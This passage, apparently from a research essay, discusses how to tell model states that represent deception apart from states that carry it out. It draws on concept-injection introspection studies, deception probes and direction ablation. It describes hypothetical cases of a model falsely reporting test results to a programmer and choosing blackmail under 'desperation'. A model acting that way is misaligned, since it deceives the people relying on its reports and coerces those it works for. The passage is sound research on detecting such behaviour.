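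Benson-Tilsen requires the twin to have enough of the original's surroundings to work in the same way, not just to resemble it. For example, a human gene can do much of what it does in a person when it is in a mouse embryo, but not when it is in a test tube. This resembles Garfield's suggestion that imagining blocks turning re-creates some of the experience of seeing them, not the blocks themselves.

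To predict what the mechanic will say next, a model might work out what his customer already knows and which falsehood she would accept, as the mechanic himself has to do. The model's state would then be about his deception by reproducing some of the planning behind it. This planning is harmless in the story because there is no real customer to mislead, but the same planning could mislead a programmer when the model reports to her.

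This is only a possibility, because a model could also predict a liar's words from phrases that liars often use in fiction, without planning how to deceive the victim. A researcher could test this by changing what the customer knows and checking whether the mechanic's predicted lie changes to suit. The researcher could then check whether the model uses the same states to adapt what it says to a user's knowledge when it misleads that user.

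### Whether a model notices an added concept

A model could be deceiving someone, or be in some other state, without having a further state *about* that one. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports experiments, first published in 2025, on whether models can notice their own states. Lindsey added the activation pattern for a known concept to a running model and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. If the pattern for "ocean" makes the model talk about the sea, the concept has affected its output, but the model need not have noticed anything. To report correctly that there is an injected thought and that it is about the ocean, the model has to use information about its own state.

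*Introspection or entropy?*, which re-examines the effect in open models, reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, reports moderate detection rates and no false alarms. Detection was best when the model answered as the assistant its developers had trained it to be, which suggests that the ability comes largely from the later stages of training.

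The absence of false alarms in trials without an injection does not rule out that an injection disturbs the model and makes it more likely to say "yes" to anything. But a general disturbance could not help the model name the right concept. *Latent Introspection* used nine concepts and measured the mutual information between the injected concept and the recovered one. The result was 0.62 bits, and it rose to 1.05 bits when the prompt accurately explained how a model might introspect. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, so the model had some of the information about which concept was injected, but far from all of it.

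The explanation in the prompt also raised the measured sensitivity to injections from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, with hardly any increase in false alarms. Yet the model still wrote that nothing had happened. The signs of detection were clear in earlier layers and faded in the last ones. Other experiments with large open models suggest that a model may detect something unusual without identifying it, and then guess a common word such as "apple". *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that a model with 7 billion weights learned to name injected concepts, including "volcano", which was not among its training examples.

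These results make a model's own statements poor evidence of whether it has deceived someone. A model that has misled a programmer may have no state about having done so, or it may have one that doesn't affect its answer when asked. A probe applied to the model's reply to "Did you lie?" can help in the second case, but in the first there is no such state to detect.

### Evidence that would tell the two kinds of state apart

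A researcher can begin by varying the topic separately from the model's behavior. She could ask the model to explain honestly how a famous fraud worked, so that the topic is deception but the model isn't deceiving anyone. She could also find cases in which the model gives a false report in a conversation about something else. A state that is only about deception should be active in the first case, and a state that is part of deceiving should be active in the second. If a direction is active in both, she needs to intervene on it to find out whether it contributes to deceiving.

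Removing the direction is more useful here than amplifying it, because amplifying almost any state about deception could make a language model write deceptive text. If the model can no longer say that the mechanic lied once the direction is removed, but still misreports the tests, then it needed the direction to understand deception and not to deceive. If it can still explain the mechanic's lie but now reports the tests correctly, the direction helped produce the false report. She would also have to check that the model can still write ordinary reports, since the false reports might have stopped only because the model can no longer write reports at all.

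*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) trained probes on spontaneous and instructed deception, and also tried to control the model's deception by changing its activations. It found that detecting deception and controlling it don't always go together, which is some evidence that being about deception and putting it into effect can be separate. Researchers could run a similar test on desperation by removing the desperation direction and checking whether the model still recognises the executive's panic but no longer chooses blackmail.

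Removing a direction might also damage both abilities. This would fit the idea that the model understands liars by re-creating their planning, and the researcher could not then sort the state into one kind or the other. She would have to look for whatever connects this planning to the model's own statements when someone is relying on them.
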